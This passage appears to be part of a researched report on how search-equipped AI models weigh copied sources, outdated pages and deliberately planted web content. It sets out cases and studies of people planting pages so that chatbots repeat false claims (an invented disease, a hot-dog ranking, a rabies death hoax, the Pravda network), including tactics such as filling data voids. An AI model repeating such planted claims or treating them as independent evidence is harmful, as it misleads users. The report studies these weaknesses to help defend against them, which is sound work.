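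Naphade also tried giving each model one document from each side of the question to start with. Llama 3.1 70B then gave paraphrases less weight than distinct documents, though some smaller models still gave them more. This suggests that copies do the most harm when the search has found only one side, which may happen when few pages address the question.

A system can make one source count as several just by splitting an article into passages, even if nothing on the web was copied. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models the same 160 words from one source, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the sources' influence by 9 to 32 points. The effects were smaller, at 1 to 13 points, when both versions had the same number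 of slots and the same total length.

### Evidence that an agent meets early or often

The order of independent reports shouldn't matter either, since multiplying the odds by 3 and then 5 gives the same result as multiplying by 5 and then 3. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, found that order and frequency both seemed to affect six research agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. These agents search many times and then write a long report. The paper's test, DeepHalluBench, consists of 100 tasks chosen because they tended to produce errors.

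The agents used far more of what they found early than of what they found later, even when the later material was more relevant. To study repetition, Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved passages by meaning and compared large and small groups that were about equally relevant to the task. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and all six ignored a larger share of the small groups. The researchers call this a preference for repeated evidence. But their counting method may explain part of the difference, because they counted a group as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, and a large group has more passages to draw on.

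The effect of order persists in newer models. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds in which they knew the right answer. The agent's first search returned three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. The agent had three actions in all, and opening a document in full used one of them. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made wrong answers more common in nine of the ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points, including 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result for Claude Fable 5 was unclear because of missing responses.

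When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order had a detectable effect on only one of them. This may explain why moving the false pages up or down the list made no significant difference in SearchGEO, where the search tool usually returned each page's text along with its snippet. Order seems to matter most when it determines what the agent reads. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but gave it in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in most trials, and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

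These experiments concern order, and the documents were not copies of each other. There seem to be no published results on copying for models this recent.

### Detecting copied text

A program can look for copies before the model reads anything. The usual method compares short runs of words. Metales and colleagues split each article into overlapping five-word sequences and computed

similarity = (sequences found in both texts) / (sequences found in either text)

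If two articles contain 500 different sequences between them and share 300, their similarity is 0.6, which was the program's threshold for treating them as copies. The program caught 92% of reprints even after the researchers had removed the agency's credit, dropped the first line and cut the last 30% of the text. But it missed all 600 articles that three language models had paraphrased.

To catch these, Metales and colleagues compared the names, dates, figures and quotations in each text. A rewrite tends to keep them, while a second reporter usually brings back new ones:

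novelty = (items only in the later report) / (all items in the later report)

A later report with ten such items, eight of which were already in the earlier one, has a novelty of 0.2. The program treated any report that scored below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When phi4 added invented names and quotations to its rewrites, the program still caught 74% of them.

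It did much worse with ordinary journalism, recognising the shared source in 11 of 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same material, such as a press release. Journalists who rewrite a press release often add a few names and figures, which makes the whole text look new even if the central claim is second-hand. Historians avoid this problem by looking for one telling match, such as a shared copying error, which a measure of overall similarity can easily miss. Metales and colleagues propose using shared errors in future, along with agency credits, ownership and times of publication.

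Tracing individual sentences would come closer to the historian's method. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models a text and the documents it came from. For each sentence in the text, the model had to find the source sentences and say whether it quoted them, condensed them, drew an inference from them or did something else, such as contradict them. A text marked up this way would resemble the editions that Langlois and Seignobos admired, which print borrowed passages in small type.

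Zhu and colleagues scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's matches that are correct with the share of the true matches it finds. After a search program had narrowed down the candidates, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 65 for finding the source sentences and 39 for naming the relationship. Without that help, its combined score was below 10. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. However, the test was easier than a search agent's task in one respect, because the original was always among the documents supplied. An agent that finds three newspaper stories may never retrieve the press release behind them.

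Removing copies helps the model that reads the remaining reports. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into real news articles and showed phi4 either every report of a claim or only one from each group of detected copies. With copies removed, the share of false claims it accepted from rewritten articles fell from 67% to 14%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. But when two sources agreed on a lie without copying each other's text, the share of false claims accepted fell only from 62% to 61%. False consensus in SearchGEO is this kind of lie, so a copy detector would probably miss it.

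Better reading of the text can't always distinguish independent witnesses from copies. Two local papers might each report, in their own words, that a mayor has resigned. Both may have sent a reporter to the town hall, or both may have relied on the same anonymous email. If the articles read the same either way, a program given only the text must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the text doesn't show where the reports came from, a system needs other evidence, such as a record of who owns the two papers or a statement from the town hall.

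### Checking independence or distrusting new names

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 264 of SearchGEO's attacks, and GPT-5.4-mini resisted all but two. According to Chen and colleagues, Claude often remarked that some of the results might be coordinated and answered from the others. These remarks are not firm evidence that Claude checked whether its sources were independent, because models' accounts of what influenced them are unreliable. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had mattered most to its answer, it was right only 26% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini rarely searched more than once, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it mostly relied on what it had learned in training. Searching more did not guarantee safety, since DeepSeek V4 Pro ran almost five searches per task and still recommended the invented product in 9.1% of the attacks.

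These results are hard to interpret mainly because all the promoted brands were invented. Chen and colleagues had good reason to invent them, since a model might already be biased for or against a real product. But a model could then get a perfect score by recommending only brands it knew. Suppose a model gives an unknown password manager odds of 1 to 999 of being the best choice. Even if it wrongly counts three false pages as independent and multiplies the odds by 27, the probability is still under 3%, and it will recommend something else. Its answer would be the same if it had detected the pages' common origin. In a smaller probe, Claude refused to recommend a genuine agent tool, which gives some support to the idea that distrust played a part.

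A test would have to vary the brand and the origin of the evidence independently to separate the two explanations. The table shows what each kind of model should do when three pages praise a product.

| Product and evidence | Model that checks independence | Model that distrusts unfamiliar brands |
|---|---|---|
| New brand, three separate product tests | Gives weight to all three | Rejects the product |
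| New brand, three rewrites of one press release | Counts one source | Rejects the product |
| Known brand, three separate product tests | Gives weight to all three | Accepts the product |
| Known brand, three rewrites of one press release | Counts one source | Accepts the product |

The pages would need equally varied wording in every case, so that a model couldn't use style as a shortcut. Evidence of the common origin, such as a company register or the original press release, would also have to be available, and the agent would need enough searches to find it, since even a careful historian would fail otherwise.

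Liu and colleagues have built part of such a test. They wrote short texts about 48 pairs of fictional products, some restating a single marketing brief and others drawing on separate laboratory, user-panel, endurance and repair data. However, they used the texts to study how splitting and merging records affected four small models that could not search. The results varied too much with the model and the order of the texts to show a general ability to recognise a common origin.

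## Can a system tell when a page was true?

Independent sources can disagree and all be correct if they describe different times. A page from 2020 that names Francis as pope was accurate when written and is still good evidence about 2020. It misleads only when a system uses it to answer a question about today.

Historians keep four dates apart:

1. When the author wrote the text.
2. When somebody posted it, or posted it again.
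3. The period during which its facts held.
4. When somebody corrected, replaced or withdrew it.

Doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists this among recommendations that were later withdrawn or narrowed. Suppose a doctor wrote a leaflet with the old advice in 2015, a clinic posted it in 2016, and a health site copied it in 2025. The newest date on the leaflet would be 2025, but its advice would be ten years old. Similar copying helped the Cwmbran story resurface after five years.

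The last two dates can also differ. A minister may leave office days before anyone updates the ministry's website. A journal may retract a paper whose result was never true, so the paper has a retraction date but no period when its result was true.

### Dates on web pages

A page may show any of these dates, or none. *When is an article actually published?* (2015) found that publishers of scientific journals gave separate dates for an article's receipt, revision, acceptance and online publication. Dates on ordinary websites are less reliable. According to *iCrawl* (2016), which describes a program for collecting web pages, a page's metadata is not a reliable guide to when the page was created.

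Some recorded publication dates are impossible. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) rebuilt a missing stretch of a large news database and took publication times from the pages' own metadata. In 8,062 records, or 2.9%, a web archive had captured the page before its recorded publication time. Either the extraction program picked up the wrong date or the publisher later changed the page.

The date of a page's first archived copy is the latest date the page could have been published. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses archive dates only in this way. But the limit applies to the archived text, and the same address may now show new text. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore fetches each page and judges its current text, regardless of the date the search engine gives. It mentions an agent in an earlier system that made an error because an undated post quoted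 a price from another day.

Search services add a further delay when they reuse saved copies of pages. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put secret codes on pages they controlled and asked AI services to report them. If a service could answer a new question about a page without sending a new request to the server, it must have kept a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused copies, even for different users. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for anywhere from 30 minutes to a day or more, and nothing in the answer showed the copy's age. None of the services could read text that appears only when a browser runs a script, so a correction notice added that way would not reach the model.

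### Why search favours the older page

Relevance scores are poor at distinguishing between versions of a document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a shop changes its returns policy from "30 days" to "60 days", a question about returns is about equally similar to both versions. The older version may have an advantage, because other sites have had more time to link to it.

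*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers, which are programs that reorder a first batch of search results, on 3,658 facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. For each fact, the re-ranker had to rank 51 passages with their dates attached, only one of which supported the current answer. The others were outdated or came from the current version of the page but didn't answer the question.

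The re-rankers' average scores ran from 24 to 66, on a scale where always putting the right passage first scores 100 and always putting it second scores 50. Of the wrong passages they ranked above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated. That share depends partly on how many outdated passages were in the pool, but An and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that rewards a close match in meaning. The re-rankers often ranked an old passage with a lot of relevant detail above the right one. The best re-ranker scored 66.3 when questions contained phrases such as "most recent", but 58.5 when only the tense showed that the user wanted current information.

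One remedy is to rank older pages lower. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH* with a search engine that held current and old versions of Wikipedia articles. Without the adjustment, an outdated page appeared in the top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. With it, the figures fell to 50% and 70%, so the adjustment removed many outdated pages but also pushed out the current page for about one question in six.

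Engineers at the Chinese search company Baidu describe a more basic problem. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, give the usual measure of freshness as

freshness = g(how recent the query needs the page to be, publication time, time of search)

where g compares the page's age with the need. The formula contains only the second of the historian's four dates. Zhong and colleagues propose a separate check on whether the information still applies to the time, version or policy the user is asking about.

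### One outdated passage among the results

Ouyang and colleagues also measured the effect of giving the model an outdated passage. They compared successive monthly versions of Wikipedia, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model turn them into questions. They tested 10,000 of the 96,124 questions. In both conditions in the table, the model read three passages, one of which contained the current answer. In the first, the other two were on similar subjects but didn't answer the question. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of those two.

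| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model's answer expressed uncertainty. Every passage came with the time of its last change, and the prompt included today's date and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The models did not follow this instruction reliably. When given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B did much better with the newer one first, and Qwen 2.5 7B did much better with it last, so their answers depended partly on the order of the passages.

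These are small or old models, but Ahmed and colleagues found a similar weakness in a stronger one. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies in which official advice or rules had been reversed, and counted only questions that a model could answer without help:

poisoning rate = (right answers that an outdated document turned wrong) / (right answers without documents)

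GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly, but switched to a wrong answer on 74 of them (89%) when given a single outdated document. Rates this high may be largely due to the prompt, which in much of the testing told models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. A Llama model abandoned 30% of its right answers without this instruction and 66% with it. For a Qwen model, the rates were 37% and 75%. The documents were also very short, with little more than a year and a recommendation, so the models had few clues to work with.

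In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. They tested 50 reversals of advice, each with one date when the old advice still applied and one after it had lapsed. The correct response was the old answer for the first date and the new answer for the second. With dates alone, the models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched answers in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when the end date came in a sentence and in all 50 when it came in a table.

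The weak result with dates alone is partly due to missing information. A document from 2015 can't contain the date on which somebody later reversed its advice, so the model has to know that from elsewhere. The experiment shows that large models can use an end date when they have one. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems store end dates and record which document replaced which. The publisher or the system around the model would have to do this.

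A model must also recognise when two pages disagree because of their age. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators read the Google results for 458 questions and labelled any disagreement. In 62 cases the cause was outdated information. The other labels were no conflict, answers that complement each other, differing opinions or findings, and misinformation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of five models, chose the right label 65.3% of the time, while always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

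Models that misjudge why figures differ may present old and new ones as conflicting claims. One model was asked how many people had visited the International Space Station. It answered 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources put the number above 260. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified the lower figures as older counts.

### Preferring whatever looks newer

Models can also wrongly favor a passage because it has a newer date. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance, then added invented publication dates and had them rank the passages again. They dated the top-ranked passage 1926, the next 1927, and so on, up to 2025 for the last. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up. For Llama 3 8B, the average date of the top ten passages moved forward by as much as 4.8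 years.

In a second test, the models chose between two passages that human judges had found equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. Llama 3 8B switched to the other passage in 25% of cases and Qwen 2.5 72B in 9%.

The preference for newer dates may be smaller than these figures suggest. The top-ranked passages always got the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made the top of the list look newer, even if the added text caused it regardless of what the dates were. Giving every passage the same date would show how much of the change came from the added text alone.

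In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), most models also followed the newer of two conflicting sources more consistently than the one labelled more reliable. Website owners can easily exploit this preference. Fang and colleagues note that most page updates are minor, and that correcting a typo can reset the "last updated" date.

A preference for new pages is especially harmful when the answer hasn't changed. An and colleagues tested a method that adds a recency score to the relevance score. It raised the ranking score from 62 to 78 on facts that had changed, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on ordinary questions with randomly dated passages. Carefully chosen instructions to the re-ranker did better, raising the score to 79 on changed facts and lowering it only to 59 on ordinary questions.

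The newest page is also the wrong source when the question is about the past. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether a function was stable in version 15.14.0 of the software Node.js. A search also returns the newer documentation for version 16.20.2, which marks the function as one that programmers should stop using.

### The pope, the mayor and the retracted paper

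Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him on 8 May. In late May and early June, journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. According to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, ChatGPT's answer to Finland's Yle named Francis as the pope, as did Copilot's and Gemini's answers to the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO.

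DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that assistants also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took over, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC story when asked about current bird flu research, according to Komersant's *AI as an "unreliable newsmaker"*. The EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems in 20% of all answers, but that figure counts outdated information and invented details together.

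We can't tell from the wrong answers about the pope whether the assistants found an old page or never searched. A model can answer with an old fact from training even if it also learned the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models sometimes did this, although a cue about the date could get them to give the newer fact.

By 2026, strong models could usually answer a direct question of this kind. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested whether the models also noticed changes that nobody had asked about. They collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the models' training data ended. For each one, they wrote a direct question, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive, and a request for recommendations, such as veteran British computer scientists who could write a new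 foreword for a book. Hoare would have been an obvious choice before he died on 5 March 2026.

The table shows how often four of the eight models succeeded when using their own search tools and high reasoning effort. For recommendations, a model succeeded if it left out the person who had died or left office.

| Model | Death, asked directly | Death, recommendation | Left office, asked directly | Left office, recommendation |
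|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |

The recommendation figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model always named the person when it couldn't search. The gap between these figures and those for the direct questions is still informative. When all the models used the same search tool, they failed on deaths mostly because they ran no search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning effort helped mainly by prompting such a search. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search at all for 23% of these requests. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, and they may check more often.

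Retracted papers pose a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) notes that scholars can miss a retraction if they read a copy archived before it, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper. A chatbot can also pass on the findings without a warning. The study tests whether open models, without search, can identify retracted articles, and measures how often they wrongly describe a sound article as retracted. An agent that can search could check the journal's current page for the article, but it would first need some sign that the article's status might have changed.

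### Dating a text from its contents

If a page has no trustworthy date, a system can try to date the text itself, as Valla did with the Donation of Constantine. The best-known recent attempt is Aeneas, a model for Latin inscriptions built by Google DeepMind (2025). Historians date these inscriptions partly by finding parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording, standard phrases or origin. Aeneas finds parallels in seconds.

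The Aeneas model draws on more than 176,000 inscriptions dating from the seventh century BC to the eighth century AD. It turns each into what Data Phoenix calls a "historical fingerprint", which it uses to find the inscriptions most similar to a new one. It identifies the correct Roman province, out of 62, for 72% of inscriptions, and according to Nature Asia it can date texts to within 13 years. Twenty-three historians tried it in realistic research tasks and found its suggested parallels useful in 90% of cases. Historians working with Aeneas were better at restoring missing text and identifying where inscriptions came from than historians or the model alone.

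Web pages are much harder to date than Latin inscriptions. Specialists had already dated many of the inscriptions, so Aeneas had reliable examples to learn from and compare with. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* describes its database as a dedicated collection of Latin inscriptions, which keeps out advertisements and rewritten copies. Most of these texts stayed unchanged after they were carved, whereas a web page may combine paragraphs from several years. An error of 13 years is also small for a Roman tombstone but too large for working out who was pope in May 2025.

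Even if a system could work out exactly when a page was written, it couldn't tell from that date how long the facts stayed true. The date would help most with reposted pages, because reposting a text changes the date at the top but not the events the text mentions.

### Two pages about the mayor of Paris

Anne Hidalgo, one of the office-holders in Phukan and colleagues' test, left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. Suppose someone asks in May who the mayor is, and a search agent finds two pages. Page A, on a conference website, is dated 10 April 2026 and advertises a speech by "Anne Hidalgo, mayor of Paris". Page B is a local news report from 30 March about her successor's first day.

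Simple rules give the wrong answer here. Choosing the page with the newer date would select Page A, which names Hidalgo. Counting pages would also favour her, because she had been mayor since 2014 and far more pages give her that title.

A historian would look for the time that each text describes. If page A mentions the March 2026 city elections as upcoming, its author wrote it before they took place, and 10 April is only the date of posting. Page A is then evidence about the time before the elections and page B is evidence about 30 March, so they don't conflict, and the agent should name the successor.

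Suppose instead that page A thanks the mayor for opening an event on 8 April. Both pages then describe the time after 28 March, so one of them must be wrong. The agent has to work out who was in a better position to know. The conference organisers may have reused an old biography, while a reporter at city hall would have seen who was in the mayor's office.

If page A contains no such clue, the agent can't settle the matter by reading it more closely, because a page written while Hidalgo was mayor could not have recorded the day she left. The agent would have to search for a later document, such as the city's announcement of the handover, even though page A looks complete and up to date. It should still keep page A, which may be the better source if the user next asks who was mayor in January.

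## What happens when pages are planted for AI systems to find?

People publish planted content so that AI systems will find and repeat it, whereas an outdated page usually misleads by accident. Whoever plants a page can also choose its date, its wording and the name at the top.

Researchers disagree about what makes this work. Some blame the models for accepting whatever a search returns. Others blame the supply of pages, because when nobody reliable has written about a subject, a search can only return what is there. A planted claim needs both a search that finds it and a model that accepts it:

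chance that an answer repeats the claim = chance that the search returns the planted page × chance that the model then endorses it

If a search returns a planted page for one question in twenty, and the model endorses the page's claim in 60% of those cases, then 3% of all answers will endorse it. Reliable pages on the same subject can lower both rates, because they compete for places in the results and give the model other sources to compare with the planted page. This calculation leaves out claims that the model learned in training.

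### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's original report in *Nature*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints, papers shared before peer review.

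The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that neither his university nor its city exists. The acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. According to the methods section, the whole paper is made up, including its 50 patients.

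By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. The chatbots gave some of these answers to questions that named the disease, and others to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the spread largely to Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But the chatbots' early answers came only a few months after the blog posts, which is very little time to train and release a model, so live search is at least as likely to explain them.

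When she described the symptoms without naming the disease, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. But the word "bixonimania" was an extreme data void. Nobody else had ever used it, so when a question contained the word, no real diseases competed with the invented one.

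But the data void can't be the whole explanation, because the preprints themselves contained the right answer. Perhaps the chatbots received only a title or a short passage, or they received the admission and didn't use it. It isn't clear from the published accounts which happened.

*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India made the same mistake, citing the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Their paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and the journal didn't retract it until March 2026. The preprint server has also taken down both preprints. Until the retraction, a chatbot looking for confirmation could have found a peer-reviewed article whose only evidence for the disease was the hoax. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, though she gives no measurements.

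### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain described an experiment for the BBC in February 2026. He had spent about 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota event that never took place. He filled the rest of the list with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini was repeating his text almost word for word, both in its app and in AI Overviews. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Claude may have been more discerning or may have been slower to pick up the page. One trial isn't enough to tell which.

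At first, some of the answers included a warning that the page might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. A historian would have ignored the sentence, because a hoaxer has as much reason to write it as an honest author does.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, but failed. Germain told Pierre-Louis that his own page probably had more support by then. His BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the claim, though the BBC article made clear it was false. As with the glue on pizza, journalists who reported a mistake may have helped it persist.

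The coverage eventually helped correct the answers too. When Gizmodo checked, Google's overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of well-known reporters. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT attributed Germain's claim to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to his page. That is good source criticism, but by then ChatGPT could read articles explaining the hoax.

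Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who hula-hoop. Pierre-Louis searched for it during their interview, and Google's overview recommended Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who doesn't exist. Google had already told Germain that it knew about the problem and was working on it.

Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In roughly 44% of cases, it drew on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found an AI answer repeating a cannabis brand's claim that its gummies were "free from side effects". Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts relied on press releases. Many pages cover these subjects, so they are not data voids in the ordinary sense. But if sellers wrote most of those pages, there may be very few independent ones.

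*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted posts about several topics on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited a made-up concept within a week, but the tools didn't pick up most of the other topics. This is consistent with planted pages doing best where they have no competition.

### A president's death from rabies

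In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes summaries above the search results, stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. It also said that his vice president, JD Vance, had died, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. The answer cited a false story from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated report from ABC News.

The rumour started in r/poisonAI, a Reddit group whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the group has 45,000 members. The group circulated a joke that Vance had died of rabies, and WKNA49 then presented Trump's supposed death as news.

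It is hard to tell what WKNA49 is. Tom's Guide calls it an official news channel, while the blog post *When the Internet Lies to AI* calls it a fake local news website. It has a name like an American television station's, so a system that ranked sources by type might well have counted it as local news.

The ABC link did a different kind of harm by making it look, at a glance, as if a national broadcaster had confirmed a local report. ABC had reported nothing of the sort. AI summaries often cite sources loosely. NPR mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

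Many reliable pages covered Trump, but reputable news organisations don't normally publish articles to announce that the president has not died of rabies. A search about Trump dying of rabies would therefore have favoured the hoax, while a search for what he had done that week would have shown that he was alive. A data void can depend on how someone words the question, so an agent can sometimes avoid it by asking a different one.

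DuckDuckGo replied that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It corrected the answer and promised updates. The explanation was accurate, but the hoaxers' intentions were clear from their group's name.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow, has a political purpose and works on a far larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites publish only material copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. One of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Because the network has so few human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, thought it was probably aimed at chatbots.

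The best-known evidence that the network's approach was working came in March 2025 from NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.

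Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network had infected Western chatbots with propaganda, and noted that it had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. But the network's sites copy other outlets, so a chatbot that repeats one of their stories may have found it in the original outlet. The number of articles is also weak evidence of how many appeared in search results.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules. They also argue that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and that it counted some answers as failures even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

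They ran their own test on 22 April 2025 with 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three about false claims that major news organisations had widely debunked, and five about details found only in Pravda stories. They put each question to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

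The 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the researchers' own. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had "groomed" the models, its sites should have turned up for broad questions too. They instead blame data voids, which are topics that few reliable outlets cover. For example, few reliable outlets report on an obscure claim about a biological laboratory in Armenia, so a search for it returns Pravda pages.

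The two explanations are closer than the dispute suggests, because a network that translates everything it can find will fill many data voids whether or not it aims at them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids deliberately, but they doubt that this one does, because it also covers so many mainstream subjects. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes possible attempts by hostile states to target voids in this way. Sadeghi and Blachez write mainly about what chatbots retrieve, whereas the reply treats grooming mostly as an attempt to get false claims into training data. Evidence against grooming through training data therefore doesn't count against grooming through retrieval.

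Data voids don't fully explain the models' failures. Four of the 34 answers used Pravda links to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side in a set of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, though the other chatbots were given the same questions on the same day. That difference could come from Copilot's model or its search engine.

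### Why the audits don't show a trend

NewsGuard also tests chatbots every month on false claims in the news. In August 2025, the ten chatbots it tested repeated such claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025).

In August 2024, however, the chatbots also refused to answer 31% of the questions. A year later they answered all of them. The share of correct answers rose from 51% to 65%, and the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35%. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. But among only the questions the chatbots answered, the share with false claims rose from 26% to 35%. They may have been answering harder questions that they would once have avoided. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

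In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected that premise, as did Google's AI Overview.

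Across all 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. The table sets this result beside the earlier ones.

| Test | Subject | Repeated the claim | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | False claims in the news | 18% | 31% refused, 51% debunked |
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda network stories | 33% | 18% unclear, 48% debunked |
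| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | 5% | 95% did not support the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% | None refused, 65% debunked |
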